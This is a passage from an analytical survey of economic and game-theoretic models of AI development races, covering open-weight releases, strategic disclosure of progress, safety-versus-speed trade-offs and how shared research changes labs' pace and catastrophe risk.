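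The learning incentive also depends on what a developer publishes. Leahy and Neary show that it disappears if outsiders can use a finding without effort or can't use it at all. A paper on a new training method falls in between, because a laboratory needs its own researchers and experiments to apply it. Running downloaded weights takes engineers but hardly any research. Publishing methods is therefore more likely than publishing weights to lead followers to do their own research.

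The effect also depends on who receives the spillover. In modelling manufacturers' research, Ceccagnoli distinguishes rivals that innovate from those that only imitate. A cloud company that hosts other developers' weights may take customers from those developers, but it produces no findings for them to learn from.

### Open weights as a free competing product

For a closed developer, an open-weight model is also a free product that its customers could use instead. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models the effect on price. A model that cost *x* to train is worth *f*(*x*) dollars a day to each of *n* identical customers. One company sells a closed model that cost *y*, and the best open model cost *x*, which is less. Customers will pay only for the difference, so over *m* days the company earns

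nm[f(y) − f(x)]

A better open model lowers this revenue. Suppose, however, that the company already has the model that cost *y* and is considering an upgrade to one that costs *z*. The upgrade adds

nm[f(z) − f(y)]

and the open model has dropped out of the formula. This is less obvious than it looks. Arrow showed that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than an outsider, because its new product replaces profits that it already earns. By cutting those profits, an open model might seem to give the company less to lose and therefore more reason to upgrade. But it cuts the profits from the upgraded model by the same amount, and the two effects cancel.

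The result changes if the company expects the open model to improve. Suppose that after *k* days a new open model arrives that is better than the company's current model but worse than the upgrade. If it cost *x*′ to train, the gain from upgrading is

nk[f(z) − f(y)] + n(m − k)[f(z) − f(x′)]

From day *k*, the company can charge only for its upgrade's improvement over the new open model, which is smaller than the upgrade's improvement over the company's old model. Suppose there are a million customers over 100 days. The current closed model is worth $5 a day to each customer, the upgrade is worth $9, and the open model is worth $2 until day 40.

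| Value of the open model after day 40 | Revenue without the upgrade | Revenue with the upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 (no change) | $300m | $700m | $400m |
| $4 (still behind the current closed model) | $180m | $580m | $400m |
| $7 (ahead of the current closed model) | $120m | $400m | $280m |
| $9 (level with the upgrade) | $120m | $280m | $160m |

If the upgrade costs $300 million, the company goes ahead in the first two cases but not in the last two. It holds back because it expects open models to pass its current model soon. A single release of an old model doesn't change the incentive to upgrade, although a company that pays for research out of its revenue may have to cut back anyway.

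The cancellation depends on customers paying in proportion to the closed model's lead. If they care more about having something better than the free model than about how much better it is, revenue might grow with the square root of the lead. Raising the open model's value from $2 to $4 then increases the gain from the upgrade by about 35%. An open release would also lead a company to upgrade sooner if it would rather not advance the frontier but wants to sell something better than the free model.

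### What the pricing model leaves out

The post lists several omissions, including that open models can make it cheaper to train closed ones. In the third row of the table, the open release reduces the gain from upgrading by $120 million. If the company can also use the release to copy a recipe or generate training data, cutting the cost of the upgrade from $300 million to $200 million, the upgrade is worthwhile again. Another developer with the same current model might not upgrade at a cost of $500 million, but would if the release halved that to $250 million. A leader whose methods are already better than those in the release saves nothing. Open releases can therefore narrow the gap and increase followers' research while lowering the leader's revenue.

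The post also leaves out the releasing developer's incentives. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), greater openness makes a model cheaper for other companies to adapt, but it can also make competing models easier to use. Companies that build on the model learn how to adapt it, which gives them a reason to stay with it. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Jamison and Yu attribute the remaining benefit to what developers learn from other people's use of their models, which improves the next generation. The estimate assumes that developers weigh these costs and benefits correctly when choosing how open to be. If it is roughly right, a developer that releases a model gains some knowledge in return, and has more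 reason to keep doing research than Arrow's argument would suggest.

Competition between closed developers matters more than competition from open models. If the best closed model is worth $5 a day and its closest closed rival $4, the leader can charge $1 a day, and raising the open model's value from $2 to $4 changes nothing. Open models affect the leader's price only once they pass the second-best closed model. The second developer earns nothing until it overtakes the leader. A model worth $9 a day would bring it $4 a day per customer as long as the open model is worth less than $5, so a trailing open model does not weaken the incentive to overtake.

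Competition between closed developers does lower the return on capability in other ways. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two AI developers that first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Competition can slow their revenue growth as both models improve, so each gains less from further scaling. According to the LessWrong post, two equally good models would also push each other's prices towards zero, unless they were good at different things. Under these assumptions, a publication that lets a second closed developer catch up could cut the leader's profits more than an open model that stays months behind. Whether the leader then does less research depends on how long it expects to stay ahead after its next advance.

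Governments may react differently, because they don't need to recover their spending from customers. Suppose a government would pay up to $40 billion for a model near the frontier, but building one from scratch would cost $60 billion, so it spends nothing. If an open release with a detailed recipe cuts the cost to $15 billion, the government spends $15 billion, even though AI services now sell for less. Another government that was already willing to pay $60 billion could now spend less.

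It might also use the savings to aim for a better model, particularly if it believes the first country with a large enough lead will dominate the others. A company can be in a similar position if its investors are paying for the chance to automate AI research first, since a few months of lower prices would matter little to them by comparison.

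## Models of what rivals do when they learn how far ahead a competitor is

In the spillover models, every publication gave rivals something they could use. Disclosing progress, such as by publishing a benchmark score, mostly doesn't, so it changes the gap only if developers respond by working harder or easing off. Most patent-race models leave out disclosure because their firms can see each other's positions from the start.

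### Announcing progress to make a rival quit

*Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models when a leader can use an early announcement to make its rival give up. Firms often announce products long before they can sell them. The paper cites a count of 123 important software products from 1985 to 1995, 60% of which reached the market at least six months after their announcement.

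Two firms each have to complete a research stage and then a development stage. The leader has finished its research with a result *x*, a number between 0 and 1 that nobody else can see. It can publish the result, and it can pay *c* to develop a product whose value will fall somewhere between *x* and 1, or (1 + *x*)/2 on average. A firm earns the full value of its product if its rival has quit, but only a fraction α of it if both reach the market, so a low α means fierce competition. A firm that expects its rival to continue will therefore continue only if

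α(1 + x)/2 ≥ c

A firm that expects to be alone needs only (1 + *x*)/2 ≥ *c* to develop. Some followers' results are good enough to develop alone but not against competition, so the leader gains by convincing them that it is going ahead. Publishing convinces them because it has a small cost that a firm about to abandon the project would not pay. But a follower with a worse result can use the publication to close a share *s* of the gap, unless the publication reveals only the leader's progress, in which case *s* is zero.

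Suppose *c* is 0.5 and α is 0.8. A follower that expects competition needs a result of at least 0.25 to continue, while one that expects to be alone will continue with any result. If *s* is zero, the leader abandons results below 0.18 and publishes the rest. Each publication has a one in four chance of making the follower quit. If *s* is 0.5, the leader publishes only results between 0.18 and 0.31. It keeps better results secret because publishing them would help the follower more than it would discourage it.

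| Situation | Example | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap development, weak competition | c = 0.3, α = 0.8 | Always continues, never publishes | Always continues |
| Moderate cost, weak competition | c = 0.5, α = 0.8 | Abandons poor results, publishes middling ones, hides the best if *s* is large | After a publication, quits if its result is below 0.25 |
| Moderate cost, fierce competition | c = 0.3, α = 0.4 | Always continues, never publishes | Quits if its result is below 0.5 |
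| High cost | c = 0.7, α = 0.6 | Publishes results above 0.4, abandons the rest | Always quits after a publication |

When competition is fierce, the follower can work out that the leader will continue regardless of its own result, so the leader's silence discourages the follower as much as publication would.

Leading AI developers look most like the first row. Their costs are enormous, but so is the prize they expect, and followers have kept going even when they were months behind. Such a leader gains nothing by trying to discourage its rivals, so if it publishes its progress, it probably has another reason. The model may fit smaller companies better, because one deciding whether to pay for another large training run might well drop the plan after seeing a competitor's scores.

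### Announcing that something works

A rival can benefit from learning only that a method exists. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a leader that has developed a new technology and can announce that it has applied for a patent. The application stays secret for 18 months, so the rival learns that the technology exists but not how it works. The rival then decides whether to pay for its own research.

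The announcement has opposite effects on that decision. It lowers the reward for success, because the follower can no longer be the only firm with the new technology and can at best avoid paying the leader for a licence. But it also makes success look more likely, since a project similar to the leader's will probably work too.

Suppose the follower thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader has the technology. Success is worth 8 to the follower if the leader doesn't have it and 2.5 if the leader does, and the research costs 2. Only the similarity between the two firms' research varies.

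| Similarity of research | Follower's chance of success if the leader succeeded | If the leader failed | Expected reward before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.2) | 60% | 40% | 2.35 | 1.50 |
| High (0.9) | 95% | 5% | 1.39 | 2.38 |

The announcement deters the follower from funding a project when similarity is low and prompts it to fund one when similarity is high.

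The leader's decision to announce also depends on how the follower will respond in the market. If firms compete on quantity, a follower that learns of the leader's better technology produces less, which helps the leader. If they compete on price, the follower cuts its price. The model therefore predicts most announcements where firms compete on quantity and do dissimilar research. Angenendt and Ganglmair found this pattern in American firms' press releases about patent applications, using product similarity as a proxy for research similarity. The finding supports the model's account of which firms announce, but it doesn't show how followers responded.

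AI developers train similar models by similar methods, so they are closer to the second row of the table. They also rarely rely on patents, so a follower whose research fails usually can't buy a licence instead. If success is then worth 6 to a follower when the leader has the technology, the announcement raises the follower's expected reward from about 3.1 to 5.7 at high similarity, and even at low similarity from 3.4 to 3.6. Announcing a new capability is therefore more likely to encourage rivals' projects than to discourage them, even if the developer keeps the method secret.

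### One choice, and a possible disaster

At worst, the firms in these commercial models lose money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which hurrying can cause a disaster for everyone. Each team has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *x* − *s* wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

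A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Teams can't spend more money in this model, so they can race harder only by giving up safety. When μ is large, differences in capability usually matter more than differences in safety.

Teams choose their safety level once, and what they choose depends on what they know. With two teams, the results are as follows (safety can't go above 1):

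- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose *s* = μ/2*e*. Giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning, but also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). A strong team will probably win, so it has more to lose from a disaster. A weak team takes more risk.
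- If both know both capabilities, the winner's safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead.

The last formula follows from what the trailing team could gain. It could overtake a leader with safety *s* only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The trailing team won't try to overtake as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. A leader with a small lead must therefore give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead. At full enmity, the chance of disaster is 10% with a lead of 0.9 and 90% with a lead of 0.1.

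Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | μ | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

If teams know only their own capability, a risky AI wins only when both teams are weak, but if capabilities are public, it wins whenever the two are close in capability, however strong they are. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/μ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/μ, so public knowledge is usually more dangerous. The fourth row is an exception because weak teams are common when μ is small, and at lower enmity a weak team that can see it is behind is more willing to let its rival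 win.

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk is never higher when developers know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that state of ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. A developer that can plot its own training losses over several years is no longer in that position.

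### When luck can beat a lead

The better team always wins in that model, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this by letting luck influence the outcome of a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

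where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 2, 65% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* was above 6, and safer when it was below. As *m* falls, luck matters more, so giving up safety does less for a state's chances of winning. Two states that know they are level respond most strongly to this, and both quickly become more careful. A state that privately knows it is weak changes less, because it still assumes it is behind and takes risks to make up for it. Showing such a state how far behind it is can persuade it to stop trying.

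Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War races, but the cases fit it only loosely. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its production of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States sped up its own programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have given up if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims. Yet when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite that year, which nobody could dispute, the United States sped up again. They attribute this to the two countries being close in the space race. The United States also kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was far ahead, with 40 to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000.

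Hostility between rivals may explain why real followers are so hard to discourage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a follower that avoids using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. There is also experimental evidence against the idea that falling behind discourages followers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that players who fell behind or saw a rival act unsafely chose unsafe development more often.

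Both of these models of information and safety fix the teams' resources in advance. They can show when news of a rival's progress makes a team less careful, but not whether it makes the team spend more.

### Restraint that a rival can see

Real developers can change their plans after they see what a rival does, and so can the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model with an endless frontier described earlier. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g* below 1. Whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at a rate of λ per year. This rate may rise with the leader's distance ahead of safety research, but the calculation is simplest if it stays constant.

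If a firm has capability *A* and its rival has capability *B*, the firm earns profits at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). Its own progress raises its profits by α per step, and its rival's progress lowers them by β, which is smaller. Two level firms that race at full speed therefore see their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If they pace themselves to match safety research, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they face no risk. With a discount rate of *r*, and current profits set to 1 a year, the two paths are worth

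Pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

Racing: 1 / [r + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing is worth more than racing when λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β), the growth that both firms give up by slowing down. Below that threshold, no equilibrium has evenly matched firms pacing forever, because either firm could do better by racing, no matter what its rival did.

Even when both firms prefer pacing, neither can bring it about alone. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − *g*)α of growth, because it gives up its own progress without slowing its rival. It avoids risk only until the rival catches up and advances the frontier again. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Between the two levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

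If α is 0.4, β is 0.3, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.15, the lower cutoff is 5% a year and the upper cutoff is 20% a year.

| Disaster rate per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibria | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing | None |
| 6% | 10 | 9.1 | Both | 8 months |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Both | 40 months |
| 25% | 10 | 3.3 | Pacing | Any |

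In the two middle rows, the threat of a permanent race can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces until either one races, and then races forever. The threat is credible because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

The last column shows what happens when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a developer keeps a new model internal for a fixed time before deploying it. Rivals see the model only at deployment, which is also when its profits and risks begin. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of 1 − *g* steps for each year of delay. Once the rival finds out, it races too, but it can go no faster than the first firm, so it never closes the gap. A longer delay makes cheating more profitable, and beyond some length the threat of a race no longer deters it. This limit is shortest when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

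This gives developers a reason to reveal internal progress early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could report on models before deployment, though this would shorten the delay only as far as developers let them publish. Cutting the delay from twelve months to six would make pacing possible at the 6% rate but would change nothing at 3%.

### Faster news does not always help

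*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once, and permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the first to stop knows that the other will follow. Both therefore stop by the point at which a firm whose rival was standing still would no longer find another step worth the risk.

If the news travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind its rival and the danger continues. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. A shorter delay removes that equilibrium, but each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

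This temptation matters most when firms only partly trust each other. In a version of the model where each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, too little trust leads to disaster whatever the firms do. With moderate trust, they may both stop immediately or both race forever. Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can then make things worse at first, because a firm may prefer to wait for that news before deciding. If the news arrives faster still, a firm gains too little by waiting, and stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again. A small improvement in transparency could therefore make an agreement to stop harder to reach.

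### Why the models give opposite advice

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams are usually safer if they know less about each other, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that they are safer if they know more. The main reason for the difference is that teams in the first model choose only once. A team that learns its rival is close can't offer to slow down if the rival does too, or respond if the rival cuts corners, so the information can only change how tempting it is to take a risk. When firms choose repeatedly, the same information lets each check that the other is holding back, and race if it isn't.

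The models also differ in what rivals learn about each other, which is how capable a rival is in Armstrong's model and what a rival is doing in Fudenberg and Koh's. When AI developers disclose progress, they mostly reveal how capable they are. They publish benchmark scores with a finished model, months after the decisions that produced it. Rivals learned from OpenAI's loss curve how far the company had come, but little about what it was training that month. To make pacing easier to sustain, developers would have to show each other work in progress, including training runs still under way.

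The repeated model seems closer to the AI industry, where companies release one system after another and can respond to what their rivals do. It becomes a worse guide if developers believe that one more advance, such as fully automated AI research, would settle the race. Their next decision would then resemble the single choice in Armstrong's model, and learning that a rival was close behind would be a reason to take more risk. Developers may also prefer to race, even when they can see everything their rivals do, if they think a disaster is unlikely or consider only the damage it would do to their own profits.

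## Models of AI races in which every lab shares its methods

Most models so far cover cases where one developer publishes, or where rivals can see who is ahead. If every lab shared its methods, no lab could keep a discovery to itself for long. Bostrom warned in 2017 that the race would then be so close that no lab could risk slowing down. By contrast, Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that labs which publish everything immediately would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together.

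### Everyone close to the frontier

Bostrom considers developers that release their code and publish their ideas as soon as they can. Once they all use the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Shared algorithms bring more developers close to the frontier because anyone with money can buy computing power, while a breakthrough may come to a single lab.

Bostrom illustrates the advantage to small labs with a formula that he calls too simple to be realistic. Building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lab with *n* researchers has all the ideas after *y* years with probability

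(1 − e^(−rny))^k

Suppose *r*, the chance that a researcher finds any particular idea in a given year, is 0.001, and a lab needs five ideas within ten years. If labs work in secret, a lab of 100 researchers has a 10% chance of finding all five, and a lab of 20 has a 0.02% chance, which is about 500 times lower. If other people's publications have already supplied four of the ideas, the larger lab has a 63% chance of finding the fifth and the smaller lab has an 18% chance.

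When shared methods keep developers close together, the leader can't pause without losing its lead. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test, and the work can start only when the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do this work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken by a less careful developer. A close race also rules out safe systems that perform worse, such as one that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe rival. Having more developers near the frontier makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

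Bostrom also gives several arguments for openness. A close race makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Outsiders can work on the safety of systems they can examine, and they may help more with safety than with capability, because a lab gets constant feedback on what its system can do but much less on whether it is safe, and so can more easily fool itself about safety. Openness about capabilities and plans would also give governments time to prepare, though labs could share these without publishing their methods. Bostrom is less persuaded that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, since developers who share code may also share its flaws.

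Bostrom expects more openness to have at most a "modest influence" on the speed of progress. A lab that gave its work away at its own expense might even slow progress. Bostrom cites a growth model by the economist Saint-Paul in which free innovations sometimes drive out a disproportionate amount of commercial research. The objection to openness therefore depends only on the gap between labs shrinking and the leader losing its freedom to slow down, not on anyone speeding up.

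That drawback arises mainly near the end of the race. Findings published long before then would probably have spread anyway, so a developer might publish now and stop when the danger grows. But rivals who expect it to stop can't be confident of sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and Bostrom considers that confidence one of the main reasons to favour openness.

### What a month's delay is worth to a racing lab

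Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, puts 5% into safety research and serves customers with the rest. A slower lab has more time for safety research before it finishes the takeoff. In Gan's scenario, each year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds.

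A lab's expected payoff is

e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (B + Πp)

Here *H* is the cumulative hazard, the total danger that all the labs create during takeoff, and e^(−*H*) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that time. The lab finishes after *T* months and discounts future money at a rate of *r* per month. If there is no catastrophe, the lab is worth *B*, and with probability *p* it also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership.

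A lab's chance of winning the prize depends on when it arrives relative to its rivals. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, so a higher κ means that being early matters more. If every lab arrived a month earlier, nobody's odds would change. The prize therefore rewards labs for gaining at their rivals' expense, which economists call business stealing.

The main scenario has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a prize worth three times *B*, and a κ of 0.075. If *B* is 1 and the labs are level, each lab's expected payoff is 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. Arriving one month early raises a lab's chance of the prize from 33.3% to 35.0%, which adds 0.05, or 2.5%, to its expected payoff. The shorter discounting period adds another 0.25%, for a total gain of 2.75%.

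The cost of arriving early is the extra danger. Let *V* be the reduction in cumulative hazard if all three labs took one more month. A single lab that waits achieves only a third of this, so it waits only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that *V* must be at least 8.25%. With *N* labs, the hurdle that *V* must clear is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, here one half. The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. A common rule that delayed all the labs together would leave their odds of the prize unchanged and bring the full reduction in danger, so it would be worth adopting whenever *V* exceeded the 0.25% lost to discounting.

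| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

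Each of the middle rows shows the result of removing one cause of the race. Removing either cause slows the labs a great deal, because the causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ to fit a further assumption, that racing labs would use half of their computing power for research. The model therefore can't predict how fast labs will race, but it can show how far their incentives would have to change before they slowed down.

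### When nobody can get ahead

Now suppose that every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. The labs then share one frontier, and its speed depends on their average research share *z*. They all arrive on the same date, so each wins the prize with probability 1/*N* and has a payoff of

e^(−H(z)) · e^(−rT(z)) · (B + Π/N)

The last bracket no longer depends on anything a lab does, so there is no reward for being ahead. Each lab also now takes into account the risk it imposes on the others. A lab that works in secret adds only a third of *V* to the danger when it brings its own arrival forward by a month. A lab that publishes can arrive a month earlier only if all the others do too, which adds the whole of *V*, so it speeds up only while *V* is below *r*. This is the same condition as under the common rule, so the labs again spend 0.06% on research, take 69 months and face a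 6% chance of catastrophe.

Under secrecy, a lab that speeds up gets all of the gain, while its rivals share the danger. When all findings are public, every lab gains and loses the same amount, so the same pace is best for all of them, even if no lab becomes more considerate. Neither the labs' payoff nor the rule they share for choosing a pace accounts for the harm a catastrophe would still do to people outside the labs.

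The slowdown occurs only because labs respond to openness by spending a smaller share of their computing power on research. If three labs pooled their research without any duplication and kept spending half their computing power on it, full openness would make the race faster and more dangerous. Gan's formulas would then give a takeoff period of about 12.5 months and an 85% chance of catastrophe.

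Each lab would also be strongly tempted to hide its findings. At the slow pace that full publication produces, a lab that secretly held a one-month head start would gain 2.75% and lose about 0.08% to added danger. Gan presents full publication as a benchmark and doesn't claim that labs would keep to it without enforcement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace themselves have to be able to see each other's progress. Under full publication, they would also need to know that a rival had published everything it knew, which is harder to check.

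### What the slowdown depends on

The payoff excludes revenue from customers during the takeoff period. If it included that revenue, labs that shared everything might do even less research than a common rule would require. Suppose a project would bring all three labs' arrival forward by a month but would use computing power that could otherwise earn one lab 0.5% of its value from customers. Leaving the danger aside, the project is worth 0.25% to each lab, or 0.75% in total. It would therefore benefit the group but not the lab that had to do it, which is the problem Arrow described.

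Competition for customers could also give labs a reason to hurry, even when their technology is identical. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch a possibly unsafe AI system now or test it first. The first to launch wins a larger share of the market, for example because its users' data improves its product. This advantage matters only if both systems turn out to be safe, because an unsafe system leaves the market. If each system has a 50% chance of being safe, both are safe 25% of the time when they are unrelated and 50% of the time when they share a design. In this example, sharing a design therefore doubles the expected gain from launching first. Similar technology can also have the opposite effect when tests are unreliable, because a firm may then prefer to let its rival launch first and see what happens. Gan's result concerns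 the speed of research, and labs that shared all their research could still rush their products out.

Gan also assumes that each lab's safety effort is fixed. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If audits raised the safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs in the model would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their speed. If labs chose their own safety effort, full publication could lead each lab to rely on the others' safety findings instead of doing the work itself.

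For all labs to share one frontier, as assumed, the lab with the most computing power would have to share its trained models as well as its methods. Suppose three labs know the same methods but train their own models, and one has twice the computing power of the others. By Gan's formulas, it would finish in about 14.4 months while the others would need 18, which multiplies its odds of beating each of them by 1.3. Bostrom expected this difference in computing power to remain.

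Labs slow down only if they believe delay makes them much safer. Gan's figures for different levels of danger imply the following results for three labs.

| Chance of catastrophe at 50% research | Secret research: length of takeoff | Secret research: chance of catastrophe | Full publication: length of takeoff | Full publication: chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 months | 75% | 69 months | 6% |
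| 25% | 18 months | 25% | 48 months | 4% |
| 5% | 15 months | 6% | 22 months | 4% |

In the last row, labs working in secret put everything they can into research, even without a prize for being first. Full publication still slows them, but only by about seven months. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger from AI are 5% to 10%. Developers who agree would have far less reason to slow down than those in the main scenario.

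### Delays, secrets and foreign rivals

Gan names three ways in which real openness falls short of complete publication, of which delay is the most common. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it publishes. A one-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, a four-month lead by 1.35, and a one-year lead by 2.5.

Gan doesn't calculate how a delay would change the hurdle, but a rough extension of the formula gives an idea. Suppose that the labs progress at a constant pace for 18 months and publish each finding after a fixed delay. If the delay is four months, a share *s* = 4/18 of their findings is still secret at the end. When a lab does enough extra research to arrive a month earlier, its rivals arrive 1 − *s* months earlier, so its head start is only *s* months. It gains 0.25% from discounting and 2.5% × *s* from better odds, and it counts the danger from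 its rivals' earlier arrival as well as its own. The hurdle becomes

(0.25% + 2.5% × s) / (1 − 2s/3)

| Delay before publication | Odds against one rival with a lead that long | Chance of the prize against two level rivals | Hurdle for a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 33% | 0.25% |
| 1 month | 1.08 | 35% | 0.40% |
| 4 months | 1.35 | 40% | 0.95% |
| 12 months | 2.46 | 55% | 3.45% |
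| Never published | – | – | 8.25% |

A four-month delay, about as long as open models currently trail closed ones, would preserve most of the benefit. The hurdle would be slightly above the 0.75% at which Gan's labs face a 12% chance of catastrophe. With a one-year delay, the hurdle would be above the level at which they face a 33% chance. But the calculation probably overstates how much of the benefit remains after a long delay, because progress in Gan's scenario accelerates. At full speed, half of the gain in capability comes in the last three months, and labs with a four-month delay would publish none of that half in time.

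Letting labs keep some research private would be more damaging than a short delay in publishing all research. A lab would assign each additional researcher to a secret project, where a head start keeps its full value, until *V* rose to the full 8.25%. If secret projects could absorb enough effort, the race could return in full while most findings were still published on time.

Published findings also reach foreign developers. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's companion paper, a foreign follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from what it learns from the leading country. If the leading country's labs slowed to the 0.06% spending share that full publication produces, the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. They would have to spend at least 0.85% to stay ahead until the end, and the chance of a global catastrophe would then be 72%. The best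 constant share that keeps them ahead is 2.5%, but the chance of catastrophe is still 57% because the follower's own systems are also dangerous.

Those figures assume that the follower learns at a fixed rate, but publication would raise that rate. If the leader stopped altogether, the follower would catch up in 12 months, or in about nine if it learned twice as fast. A foreign developer that also published everything would join the shared frontier, but one that read what others published and kept its own findings secret would be a problem. To prevent this, labs would have to share with each other but not with the world, which is not openness in the usual sense.

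### More labs in the contest

In Gan's model, the race intensifies if publication brings another lab to the frontier without making everything public. The hurdle for a month's delay is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Over the same range, the share of computing power used for research rises from 11% to 50% and then to the 95% limit, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%.

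Closing a lead has a smaller effect in the same direction. When one lab is a year ahead of two level rivals, the better odds of winning from arriving a month earlier are worth about 2.1% of the leader's expected payoff and 2.3% of each follower's. When all three are level, they are worth 2.5% of each lab's expected payoff. In the patent-race example, effort jumped much more when a follower drew level, because only the first to finish got anything. In Gan's model, a lab that arrives a little late still has a good chance of winning the prize.

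In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), labs can move resources between safety and speed, unlike in Gan's model. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more labs, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed and less into safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

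Above a critical market size, firms in this model race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises the risk of catastrophe in markets above the critical size, but lowers it in smaller markets, where firms can use the extra resources for safety work as well.

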